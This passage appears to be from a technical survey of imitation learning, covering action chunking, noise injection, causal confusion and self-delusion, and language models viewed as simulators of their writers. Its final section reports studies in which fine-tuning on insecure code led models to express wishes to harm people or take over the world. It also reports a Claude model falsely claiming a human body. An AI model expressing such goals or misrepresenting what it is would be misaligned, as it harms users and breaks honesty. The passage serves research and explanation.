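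Their experiments didn't enforce this last assumption. The preprint of the same work, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describes networks that predicted between 1 and 16 actions at a time on a task built like the one above. All of them fit the recordings almost perfectly, but error still grew exponentially with frequent feedback, and longer chunks reduced it. In Tool Hang, a precise assembly task for a simulated arm, executing more of each chunk raised the success rate sharply up to a point, then lowered it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no low-level stabilizing controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

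*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* gives success rates in percent for imitators trained on human demonstrations:

| Task | Acts on the current observation | Executes chunks | Acts on an older observation | Acts with a random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
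| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The last two columns suggest another explanation, that chunks help because their actions depend on older observations. The imitators in these columns choose a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old, and they get most of the benefit of chunks. People pause when they grasp a drawer handle, and the current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but an older one can. Older observations also tend to contain less accumulated error. For smooth deterministic dynamics, acting on an observation k steps old lowers the worst-case growth from 2ᴴ to order (k + 1)^(H/k), as does executing chunks of k actions. With H = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰.

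Pauses can't explain Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang, because their demonstrator was a deterministic network that received the full state as input. With human demonstrators, several mechanisms probably contribute.

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested directly whether robot tasks have the stability that the theorem assumes. In 12 simulated manipulation tasks, he disturbed one action, replayed the rest of the sequence, and fitted a growth rate to the deviation. He classified a state as stable if the deviation at least halved over the measured period, unstable if it at least doubled, and neither if the change was smaller or statistically unclear. Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states in each task were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable. Over eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. Deviations typically grew quickly at first and then leveled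 off.

A deviation that levels off can't grow exponentially from a single error, but the theorem requires deviations to shrink. The measurements are compatible with slow shrinkage after an initial rise, so they don't refute the theorem, but they make stability a weaker explanation for the gains on these benchmarks. Replanning at every step rarely made a growing deviation shrink either. In these tasks, the imitators had not learned to correct their errors reliably, so more frequent feedback helped only a little.

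Chunks also make a robot slower to react. At 20 actions per second, a robot executing a chunk of 32 actions goes 1.6 seconds without using new observations. If someone moves a cup during that time, the robot reaches for the cup's old position, while a human demonstrator would follow the cup. A chunked imitator can therefore match its demonstrator closely in undisturbed runs but poorly when something unexpected happens.

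### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable on their own, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead. In half of the runs, they add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the robot executes them, but they record the actions the demonstrator intended. DART also adds noise, but adjusts it over several rounds to match the imitator's errors, whereas this method uses one fixed noise level and collects all the data in advance.

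The noise works because it enters the system through the actions, as the imitator's mistakes do. It pushes the demonstrator furthest in the directions where a small action error causes a large deviation, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the imitator needs them most. The noise doesn't have to explore every direction. If the demonstrator stabilizes the system, everything is smooth, and the noise level σ is not too large, the squared error over a run is at most of order H/σ² times the squared action error on the mixed recordings.

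The undisturbed runs matter because noise in many dimensions is rarely close to zero. If a demonstrator normally brings the system to rest at a point, noise will almost always keep the system some distance from that point. Two policies can then agree on all the noisy recordings and still differ at the resting point, where the robot would spend most of its time.

On HalfCheetah, with runs of 300 steps, this method did about as well as DAgger and DART, each of which collected data over five rounds. Training on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones failed badly at high noise levels. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, moderate noise reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Both demonstrators were trained networks, so these experiments did not test whether the disturbances would tire a human demonstrator.

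Noise is hard to combine with long action chunks because the imitator predicts each chunk from a single observation. It can't see the later disturbances that the demonstrator was correcting, so those corrections look like random variation in the training data.

### Why regret stayed flat on Walker2d

Foster and colleagues' walking experiment also used continuous actions, yet regret hardly changed with the horizon. This is consistent with the exponential lower bounds, which prove only that some systems are difficult. If the learned policy keeps the walker stable, small action errors have limited effects however long it walks. A walking cycle also passes repeatedly through similar states with slight variations, which may show an imitator how its demonstrator corrects them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the stability of those imitators.

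The log-loss theorem can apply to continuous actions if the demonstrator's actions are random. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means 0.01 apart have a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0025, far below the maximum of 2.

Flat regret is also only weak evidence that the learner's movements match the demonstrator's, since a walker half a stride behind its demonstrator earns almost the same reward.

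### A certified steering controller

When the dynamics are known, engineers can check an imitator's stability before it drives. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small car on an indoor track. The demonstrator was a program that used a model of the car to plan the next ten steering actions, applied the first, and planned again. The imitator was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which needs much less computation than the demonstrator.

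The model describes the car by four numbers: its sideways distance from the path, its heading error, and the rates at which both change. The proof looks for a measure of total deviation,

V(x) = xᵀPx, positive unless x = 0,

that decreases at every step. The network's nonlinear units complicate this, but their slopes always lie between 0 and 1, so a single matrix inequality can cover all their possible outputs. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is negative, V keeps falling and the deviation tends to zero. Vu and colleagues call the distance of this eigenvalue below zero the certificate margin. During training, they add a penalty of −log(margin), which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If an update still breaks the certificate, the algorithm looks for the nearest certified weights, and it keeps the previous network if it finds none. Only certified networks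 drive the car to collect data for DAgger.

Their full method combines this penalty with two other objectives. One is ordinary imitation. The other is the amount by which the imitator's action raises the cost of the demonstrator's best remaining plan. The main results on the real car were:

| Controller | Certificate margin | Average steering difference from demonstrator | Typical distance from path (root mean square) |
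|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | – | – | 4.15 cm |
| Cloning | 0.0214 | 3.21° | 5.65 cm |
| Cloning with DAgger | 0.0249 | 1.82° | 4.66 cm |
| Full method | 0.0316 | 2.89° | 4.30 cm |
| Full method with DAgger | 0.0362 | 2.31° | 3.88 cm |

Of the imitators, the full method with DAgger stayed closest to the path, and it tracked the path slightly better than the demonstrator did. Another imitator matched the demonstrator's steering more closely.

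Plain cloning also passed the certification test, so the test didn't separate good imitators from mediocre ones. The certificate covers a linear model with four variables, while the network on the car took eight inputs, including the curvature ahead and its own previous steering angle. It proves that deviations from the path die out, but a controller can achieve this while steering quite differently from its demonstrator. A guarantee of fidelity would also need a limit on the imitator's action error and the stronger form of stability, defined by comparing any two runs.

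## Causal confusion and feedback from the imitator's own actions

The steering network on the indoor track received the previous steering angle as an input. In recordings, the previous action predicts the next one very well. In a rollout, however, the previous action comes from the imitator, so an imitator that relies on it tends to repeat its own mistakes.

### The brake light

Causal confusion means predicting the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the whole scene learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network with the dashboard masked out learns to brake for pedestrians and drives better, although it has less information.

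Suppose the driver brakes once every 500 steps, for 50 steps at a time. An imitator that brakes exactly when the light is on is wrong only twice per 500 recorded steps, when the driver starts braking and when the driver releases the brake. Its accuracy is 99.6%, but when it drives on its own it never brakes, because the light comes on only after it has braked. An imitator that watches for pedestrians and is right 99% of the time scores lower on the recordings.

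The "do" notation from the theory of causation expresses the difference. P(brake | light on) is how often the driver brakes when the light happens to be on, which is 98% here. P(brake | do(light on)) is how often the driver would brake if somebody switched the light on at random moments. That is still 10%, because the driver ignores the light. The imitator needs the second probability because its own actions set the light during a rollout.

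De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the imitators' inputs in five simulated tasks. In the Atari games, they printed it as a number on the screen. With or without the extra input, the imitators had almost no error on held-out recordings. Those without it approached the demonstrator's reward as the number of recordings grew, while those with it needed many more recordings or never reached that level. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on recordings and the reward.

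They found the same pattern in earlier work by Dequan Wang and others on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions had a better validation score than one without them (0.83 compared with 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far (145 compared with 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions.

### Searching for the right inputs

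If an observation has n separate features, the demonstrator could be using any of 2ⁿ subsets of them. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to cover all of these subsets. At each training step, they hide a random subset of features and indicate in the network's input which ones are hidden. The trained network can then act on any chosen subset.

They find the right subset by intervening. They can run the policy for one subset, record its total reward, and fit a linear model of how much each feature contributes. They then try the subsets that the model predicts will earn high reward. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, but the linear model has only about 30 weights to estimate. Alternatively, they can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies for different subsets disagree most.

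Running policies recovered the correct features within tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper, two standard control tasks. On Hopper, an established method that trains an imitator to make its runs resemble the recordings needed about 1,500 runs. Asking the demonstrator also worked on these two tasks, but not on the Atari games. On the two control tasks, it took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to earn similar rewards.

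The method depends on having separate features, so for the Atari games another network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Mixing MountainCar's inputs together by a fixed rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 when the team ran policies and from −140 to −165 when they asked the demonstrator.

Searching by reward also finds the features that lead to the best performance, which may not be the ones the demonstrator uses. If a driver really slows down for billboards, the search would probably remove that habit from the imitator.

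### The previous action as a shortcut

A well-known example in driving is the inertia problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is true at almost every step of a wait at a red light, so once the car stops, it may never set off again.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the general version the copycat problem. They expect it when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the imitator can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive camera images are often enough to infer that action.

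To test this, they hid velocities in six simulated robot tasks and gave the imitator two consecutive observations. They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If an imitator copies its own past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the demonstrator's, and they were in all six tasks. On Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator's actions and 0.0011 for the imitator's. On Humanoid, it was 0.69 and 0.018. Some HalfCheetah imitators never started to move. The test needs no reward, so it is a useful check on fidelity.

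The second observation still raised the reward in five of the six tasks. Here the shortcut reduced the value of extra information but usually didn't make it harmful.

Wen and colleagues' remedy is to train a second network to reconstruct the previous action from the imitator's internal features, and to train the imitator to prevent that reconstruction. Because the second network also receives the current action, the imitator has no reason to discard the information the two actions share, which it needs to predict well.

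| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from two observations | 293 | 592 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 |
| DAgger with 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 |
| Demonstrator | 1,780 | 2,428 |

On Hopper recordings, a simpler version of the method had about ten times the prediction error of behavioral cloning, but it earned more than twice the reward. The method can also overcorrect. On Walker2d and Reacher, the resulting imitator's actions were harder to predict from its past actions than the demonstrator's were.

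### Confusion about causes, or covariate shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that most of these failures come from covariate shift rather than anything specific to causation, and that feedback from the imitator's actions into its inputs makes the shift worse.

Their main argument is that the recordings in de Haan and colleagues' experiments contained all the true causes as well as the misleading cue, so enough varied data should show which is which. In the brake-light example, 100,000 recorded steps include 200 when the driver brakes with the light still off and 200 when the driver releases the brake with the light still on. A sufficiently flexible imitator can learn from these 400 steps that the light doesn't matter. If it fails to, the cause is too little data or too limited a model.

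Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of the imitator's visit frequency to the demonstrator's. As before, e is the error rate on the demonstrator's states, e′ is the error rate on the imitator's own states, and μ is the recoverability constant.

| Regime | Conditions | Remedy | Reward lost with the remedy | Reward lost with cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
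| Easy | The imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy | More recordings and a flexible model | Falls to zero | Falls to zero |
| "Goldilocks" | It can't, but C is finite | Recordings and a simulator | μeH, with e measured after reweighting | min(CμeH, eH²) |
| Hard | It can't, and C is infinite | A demonstrator who answers questions, as in DAgger | μe′H | eH² |

For the middle regime, they propose a family of algorithms called ALICE. One version runs the imitator in a simulator to estimate how often it visits each state, then weights each recorded example by the ratio of the imitator's frequency to the demonstrator's. If the imitator meets pedestrians with the brake light off ten times as often as the driver did, those examples count ten times as much. Training on the weighted examples changes which states the imitator visits, so the process has to repeat. The demonstrator doesn't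 need to answer any questions, but must have visited every kind of state that the imitator reaches.

As evidence, Spencer and colleagues cloned demonstrators on standard benchmarks from 25 recordings each. The imitators scored 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the demonstrator's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with 4,487. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and report reasonable results from it using better optimization and different models. Since cloning did so well, these benchmarks couldn't show whether ALICE improves on it.

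The easy regime is harder than its name suggests, because Spencer and colleagues' claim requires recordings that cover all the relevant combinations of inputs. Simchowitz and colleagues' two control systems had identical recordings, so an imitator able to represent either demonstrator still couldn't tell which one to copy.

### A shortcut that solves the training problem exactly

Guo and colleagues reply that at least one kind of causal confusion doesn't come from a shortage of data. They study robots with a large base model that stays fixed. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and a small network learns to correct the base model. The training target is

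correction = operator's action − base action,

and the robot executes the base action plus the predicted correction.

It seems natural to give the small network the base action as an input. But its training error is then

predicted correction − (operator's action − base action)
= (base action + predicted correction) − operator's action.

The second line is the error of an ordinary policy trained to output the operator's action directly. Any such policy can be written as the base action plus a correction, because the network can subtract the base action it was given. The two training problems therefore have the same solutions, and the network can cancel the base model and learn the whole task from a few takeovers. Guo and colleagues stress that this is an exact solution of the training problem, so more data can't remove it.

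In a simulated task where a robot places a thermal pad, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials. Adding a correction network that did not receive the base model's action as input raised success to 95.0%, while adding one that received it lowered success to 40.0%. In many of the failures with the second network, the gripper hovered over the target until time ran out. The average overlap between pad and target was still higher with this network than with the base model alone (50.9% compared with 39.3%).

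The theorem is correct but proves less than it may seem to. With enough takeovers and a large enough network, a policy that cancels the base model and copies the operator would perform well wherever takeovers had occurred. This shortcut does harm because the network is small and the takeovers are few, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis. Withholding the base action doesn't strictly rule out the shortcut, since a large network could infer the base action from the same camera images.

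### Evidence that would separate the diagnoses

Switching the brake light on at random would show whether an imitator relies on it, but both sides already expect that it sometimes does. A more informative experiment would train imitators with and without the misleading input while increasing the number of recordings and the size of the model. If the problem is limited data or a limited model, the gap between them should close. In De Haan and colleagues' results, more recordings closed the gap in some tasks but not in others. Guo and colleagues' ablation would need to be repeated with many more takeovers and a larger correction network.

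Another test is to retrain the imitator on the same recordings, weighted to match the states it visits. If it improves, covariate shift was at least part of the problem. Reweighting can't help when the demonstrator used information that the recordings don't contain. Spencer and colleagues accept that such hidden causes lead to failure even with unlimited data.

### The two doors

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a perfect predictor can become a bad imitator. It uses a version of a problem in which a prize is behind one of two doors, and the demonstrator always knows which one but the imitator doesn't.

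Let θ be the door with the prize, with each door equally likely. In the recordings, the demonstrator opens each door half the time, so the imitator tosses a coin. Say it opens door 1. A model of the recordings then gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × ½) / ½ = 1.

The model is now certain that the prize is behind door 1. That would be the right conclusion if the demonstrator had opened the door, but a coin toss reveals nothing about the prize. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention. It replaces P(a | θ) with a probability q(a) that doesn't depend on θ, and q then cancels:

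P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = q(1) × ½ / (q(1) × ½ + q(1) × ½) = ½.

Ortega and colleagues call the first result a self-delusion. The general rule is to update on what happens after one's own actions but never on the actions themselves.

With repeated choices, the error can sustain itself. Their second example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the odds in favor of machine 3 over any other machine should fall to a third. But if the imitator also counts its own play as the demonstrator's, it multiplies the odds by 60/10 = 6. The odds then double overall, so losing on machine 3 makes the imitator more confident that it is the best.

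Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method. The imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs when it conditioned on its own actions, but ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three when it treated those actions as interventions.

### When a longer history helps

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varied how often the demonstrator erred in this kind of problem and how often the feedback was false. They compared two ideal learners that knew all the probabilities and differed only in whether they counted their own actions as evidence. The learner that didn't count them matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that did either matched the demonstrator or stuck with its first choice, and small changes in the settings could switch it between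 the two. Where it stuck with its first choice, it was right in only a fifth of runs even after 2,000 steps. More data or a larger model would not have helped, because both learners were already ideal.

The boundary is sharp because a false belief sustains itself once the imitator's own actions add more evidence for it, on average, than the feedback removes. With five options and a demonstrator that errs 10% of the time, we can calculate that this happens when between about 3% and 97% of the feedback is false. Feedback that is nearly always false is informative again. If the demonstrator errs 40% of the time, the range shrinks to between about 14% and 86%. A less consistent demonstrator is safer to copy here because its actions reveal less about what it knows.

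Swamy and colleagues also prove a more general result for hidden information that stays fixed during a run. They assume that a long enough history lets the imitator work out what it needs to know. Let the horizon H go to infinity and consider the average reward lost per step:

- For methods such as DAgger, the loss is at most μ times the error rate that remains late in the run. If that error vanishes, so does the loss.
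- For cloning, the bound is the sum of the errors at all steps, including the early ones. On some tasks it really does lose about that much, even though its error on the recordings tends to zero.
- For methods that compare the imitator's runs with the recordings in a simulator, the loss is at most the remaining mismatch. The demonstrator need not answer any questions.

Some tasks therefore require interaction, but interaction with the environment alone can be enough. It doesn't help if the imitator learns nothing from the feedback or can't undo its first mistake. For example, if the game ends after one door, no imitator can win more than half the time.

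In a simulated running task, the demonstrator knew the required speed, but the imitator saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the imitator a history of five steps made cloning worse but did not seriously hurt DAgger. DAgger eventually predicted the demonstrator's actions better with the history than without it.

The theorem concerns average reward, so an imitator can make early mistakes and still satisfy it. In these problems, an imitator without the demonstrator's knowledge cannot match the demonstrator over whole runs, because it has to explore first. If the demonstrator never opens the wrong door and the imitator does so in half of its runs, the total variation distance between their distributions of runs is at least one half, however well the imitator does later.

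### Self-delusion in language models

A language model's context mixes text written by people with text the model generated. Ortega and colleagues apply the same argument to this case, with θ standing for any information that the human writers had and the model lacks. If the model generated the second word of a context and a user wrote the others, the second word should not count as evidence about θ.

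A customer service agent who writes "Your parcel is in Leeds" has normally looked it up. A model that imitates such agents but can't look up the parcel may still name a city, and then continue as if it had checked. If the customer objects, the model treats its own earlier statement as evidence that the customer is wrong.

The error arises only when part of the text comes from outside the model. If a model generates a whole text alone and its probabilities are right, sampling each token given the earlier ones reproduces the distribution of human texts exactly. For example, its stories about someone who opens a door and finds a prize will follow the same distribution as human stories of that kind. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem is small when the outside text reveals most of what the writer knew.

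Their remedy is to train the model as in DAgger, with an informed demonstrator labeling histories that contain the model's own actions. In this setting, such labeling is needed even if the model could represent the demonstrator perfectly. Recordings can't replace it because, if the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, no other recording can safely supply the continuation. The hidden information may have been different in that run.

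### What each remedy needs

Other recent remedies collect extra information while the demonstrator performs the task. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) records where people look. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) has people attach markers to important objects and describe what matters in words. An earlier method, *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023), controls how each recording starts.

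| Remedy | What it needs besides recordings | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Search over inputs (de Haan and colleagues) | Rewards, or answers from the demonstrator | Needs separate features |
| Hiding the previous action (Wen and colleagues) | Knowing that the previous action is the misleading cue | No significant gain with images |
| Reweighting (Spencer and colleagues) | A simulator | The demonstrator must have visited the imitator's states |
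| Gaze (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | Eye tracking during training | Not designed for the copycat problem |
| Markers and descriptions (Dai and colleagues) | People who can say what they rely on | Some cues are unconscious |
| Controlled starts (Pfrommer and colleagues) | Control and measurement of the starting state | May keep misleading inputs |
| Training on the imitator's own histories (Ortega and colleagues) | Answers from an informed demonstrator | The demonstrator must stay available |

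Only the last remedy is meant for information that the imitator can't observe. The others help it choose among inputs it already has.

GABRIL trains the imitator's image network to be most active where the person looked. This works if people's gaze doesn't depend on the misleading cues, which is plausible for a number in the corner of a game screen but doubtful for anything that distracts a driver. In 15 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, GABRIL scored on average 27% higher than cloning, compared with 18% for the best competing method on its own. In simulated driving, the gain over cloning was about 8%. The imitator needs no gaze data after training, and in two games it still did reasonably well when only a fifth of the recordings included gaze data.

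Dai and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to fetch a coffee cup. If the cup is always beside a bowl, reaching for the cup and reaching for a spot next to the bowl fit the recordings equally well, and more recordings of the same scene won't show which one is intended. A single marker on the cup resolves the ambiguity. Moving the bowl between demonstrations would too, but the person would have to think of it.

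Pfrommer and colleagues deliberately vary the starting state, such as an object's position. They then test each input and hide it from the imitator unless some part of the starting state affects both that input and the demonstrator's actions soon afterwards. They prove that this never hides an input the demonstrator uses, provided the demonstrator follows the same rule throughout, responds within a known time and attends only to information about the underlying state. The method does not require rewards or answers from the demonstrator. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

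Theory can also identify cases where recordings are enough even though they omit information the demonstrator had. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns and an imitator that has only video. Given a diagram of which variables affect which, its algorithm determines whether the imitator can match the driver's performance and, if so, finds a policy for each action. Someone has to supply the diagram, which may be harder to do for a busy street than recording the sound.

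## Language models as simulators of the people who wrote their text

A recorded drive has one demonstrator, but a single language model learns to continue text from millions of writers, most of them anonymous. We therefore have to specify whom the model is imitating before we can ask how faithfully it does so.

### A rule and its characters

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus compared a model trained only to predict text with the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but are not themselves part of it. Likewise, the model is a rule for extending text, which janus calls a simulator, and the people who speak in the text are characters the rule runs, which janus calls simulacra. A character may have a goal, tell lies or fail an exam without any of this being true of the rule, which could equally well continue the speech of that character's opponent.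 Better prediction doesn't make the characters more capable, since a model that perfectly predicted a weak chess player's moves would lose as often as the player does.

janus accepts that this is behavioral cloning but finds the term misleading, because it suggests a single demonstrator. A prompt can select any of a huge number of writers, or describe somebody who never existed, and it changes with every token the model adds.

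The essay's claim about fidelity can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Training rewards the model for assigning the right probabilities to the next token of its training text.
2. Sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating the process turns predictions into a rollout.
3. Therefore, as prediction improves, rollouts develop more and more like the training text.

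In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves state a stronger hypothesis, that a model trained on prediction simulates the causal processes that produced the text. The argument above requires only that the model produce the right text, whatever computation it uses.

### Good prediction and bad generation

The conclusion holds exactly for a perfect predictor, because correct next-token probabilities multiply to give correct probabilities for whole texts. Ryan Greenblatt (2023) grants this in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, while arguing against the frame in general.

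Even here, the model simulates the writers only under two conditions. First, it has to sample from its probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split among writers becomes 69/31. Second, the prompt has to be something the training distribution could contain, because the probability of a continuation is P(prompt and continuation) / P(prompt), which is 0/0, and so undefined, for a prompt that nobody would ever write.

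Real models are imperfect, and prediction training never scores them on text they have generated. Greenblatt describes a good language model altered to give a 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in the training data, and to repeat that token forever once it has appeared. On recorded text, the change raises the loss by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per token (the post's figure of 0.101 is a slip). But half of the texts the model generates contain the token within the first 69 steps, and 99.996% contain it within 1,000. The model could do anything after the token without changing its training loss, because no training text contains it.

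Over a text of 1,000 tokens, this extra loss adds up to 10, so the original model makes the text about 23,000 times as probable as the altered one. If training were a choice between the two models, a single text of this length would be enough to select the original. The example therefore shows that a low average loss guarantees little over a long run, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce models like the altered one.

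In Greenblatt's second example, which is harder to dismiss, every document begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Whoever made the documents picked the random tokens first, computed their hash and put it in front. A model that writes from left to right has to produce the hash first and can't find tokens to match it, so its own texts almost never contain the match found in every training document. The model could check for a match and behave in any way after a mismatch without affecting its training loss.

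With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this model's loss is far higher than that of a predictor with unlimited computing power, by more than 320 per document. But no feasible model does better, so an engineer comparing real models would see nothing wrong. This is misspecification due to limited computation. It also counts against the strict form of Bereska and Gavves's hypothesis, because the model can't follow the process that made the documents even when it predicts them as well as any practical model could.

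Greenblatt observed in 2023 that models sampled at temperature 1 often got stuck in repetitions that would be very unlikely in human text. He was not confident that the gap between prediction and generation explained this.

### One writer or a mixture

Greenblatt also objects to the word "simulation" because it suggests a particular person in a particular situation, whereas a prediction averages over everyone who might have written the text so far. He gave a model the opening of a mock news story about the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical paper *The Onion*, but it presumably could not identify which of the paper's writers wrote it or when it appeared.

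In the discussion under *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a defender of janus replied that a simulator runs a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text gives more information. Greenblatt agreed that this was the right reading of janus's essay and called his own point narrow and pedantic, since it was mainly about how people normally use the word "simulator".

Mixing predictions across possible writers affects how faithfully a model imitates any one of them. Suppose two columnists are equally likely to have written an opening paragraph, and one begins 30% of sentences with "However" while the other begins 10% that way. The model should begin the next sentence with "However" 20% of the time, which is right for neither columnist. If it samples that word, the odds favor the first columnist by three to one, and the rest of the text will lean toward that columnist's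 style. A perfect predictor produces each columnist's texts at the right rate over many rollouts, but which columnist it imitates in a single rollout depends on chance.

Others who replied to Greenblatt defended janus's vocabulary on practical grounds. Lawrence Chan argued that it separates the model from its characters, while talk of prediction leads people to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to minimize its loss. Charlie Steiner thought the biggest pitfall was imagining that the model simulates physical reality. In his view, the text itself is the state that evolves, and the model has learned rules for how it changes. Greenblatt answered that this description is not very informative, because any random process fits it when the state is the entire history. Steiner mostly agreed and added that any interesting structure has to come from the training text. Neither side disputed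 that imperfect predictors can generate bad text.

### When a model recognizes its own text

In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes expects errors to accumulate in long generations until the text no longer resembles what the model learned to predict. A capable model may then detect that a language model wrote the text and continue it accordingly, for instance by imitating earlier models whose outputs are in its training data.

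Even an excellent predictor could make one slip and then go on to make more. Suppose that 1% of the training text is machine-written and that a certain kind of slip is ten times as common there as in human text. A model imitating a person makes one such slip by accident. Leaving aside the evidence from the other words, the probability that a machine wrote the text rises from 1% to 9%. It rises to 50% after a second slip and 91% after a third, at which point the best prediction is more machine text, slips included. Slips can also lead to more slips without any machine text in the data, because a slip is evidence of a careless human writer too.

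Such a continuation is faithful to the training data as a whole but not to the person the model started out imitating. This compounding error differs from a car's, because the car errs more once it reaches a situation its training data didn't cover, while the language model's training data may cover the situation well.

Models have some ability to recognize who wrote a text. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, janus reports testing whether the pretrained version of GPT-4 could identify two commenters from the text of their comments alone. It gave the correct name about 92% probability for gwern, a prolific pseudonymous essayist, and about 6% for Barnes. Jacob Pfau replied that gwern is an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the forum. If a model can recognize a writer from style, it can probably recognize machine text when its training data contain enough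 of it.

janus had reported GPT-3 runs that stayed coherent for up to hundreds of pages, which might seem to answer Barnes. But one defender pointed out under Barnes's post that janus's long runs probably involved a fair amount of human input, such as choosing between continuations or editing the prompt. They are then evidence of what a person and a model can write together, and say much less about an unattended rollout.

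Another worry is that a model might learn to steer text toward passages that are easy to predict. Barnes notes that training rewards a model for computing things early in a text that help it predict later tokens. The commenter porby replied that this affects the model's internal computation but shouldn't bias its output. If two continuations are equally likely, favoring the one that leads to easier text makes the current prediction worse and doesn't improve later ones, because in training the recorded text comes next regardless of what the model predicted. So prediction training gives the model no incentive to drift toward easier text, although it doesn't correct drift that arises by accident.

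Barnes also describes an error that looks like failed imitation but may be faithful. In her example, a model was asked what a blog post said about the history of NLP, but the prompt included only the post's title, "The Future Of NLP". The model made up a summary. She suggests that this happens partly because training documents often have text missing, for example where it was inside an image. People who wrote about those documents could see the image, so the training data does show people describing text that the model can't find.

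### From predictor to assistant

Companies train most deployed models further, on dialogues between a user and an assistant. One commenter under Greenblatt's post noted that the number a model assigns to each possible next token then reflects something more like how good the token is by the standards of this later training, rather than its probability in any body of text.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that much of janus's account still holds after this step. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mainly interact with this character. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They say the idea isn't new.

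A strict version of the account treats each training example as evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a competent and honest programmer, 9% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, these characters write code with a security hole 1%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one training example with such a hole, the probabilities become 28%, 56% and 16%. After two, they are about 1%, 58% and 40%. If the user had explicitly asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities would hardly have changed.

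Betley and others found that training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests also made it express a desire to harm people or take over the world. This didn't happen when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code. Berglund and others trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

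Marks and colleagues also point to behavior that nobody would deliberately train. Claude has written of "our ancestors" and "our biology", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Lu and others found evidence inside the networks too. A direction in the network's internal activity separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in the pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

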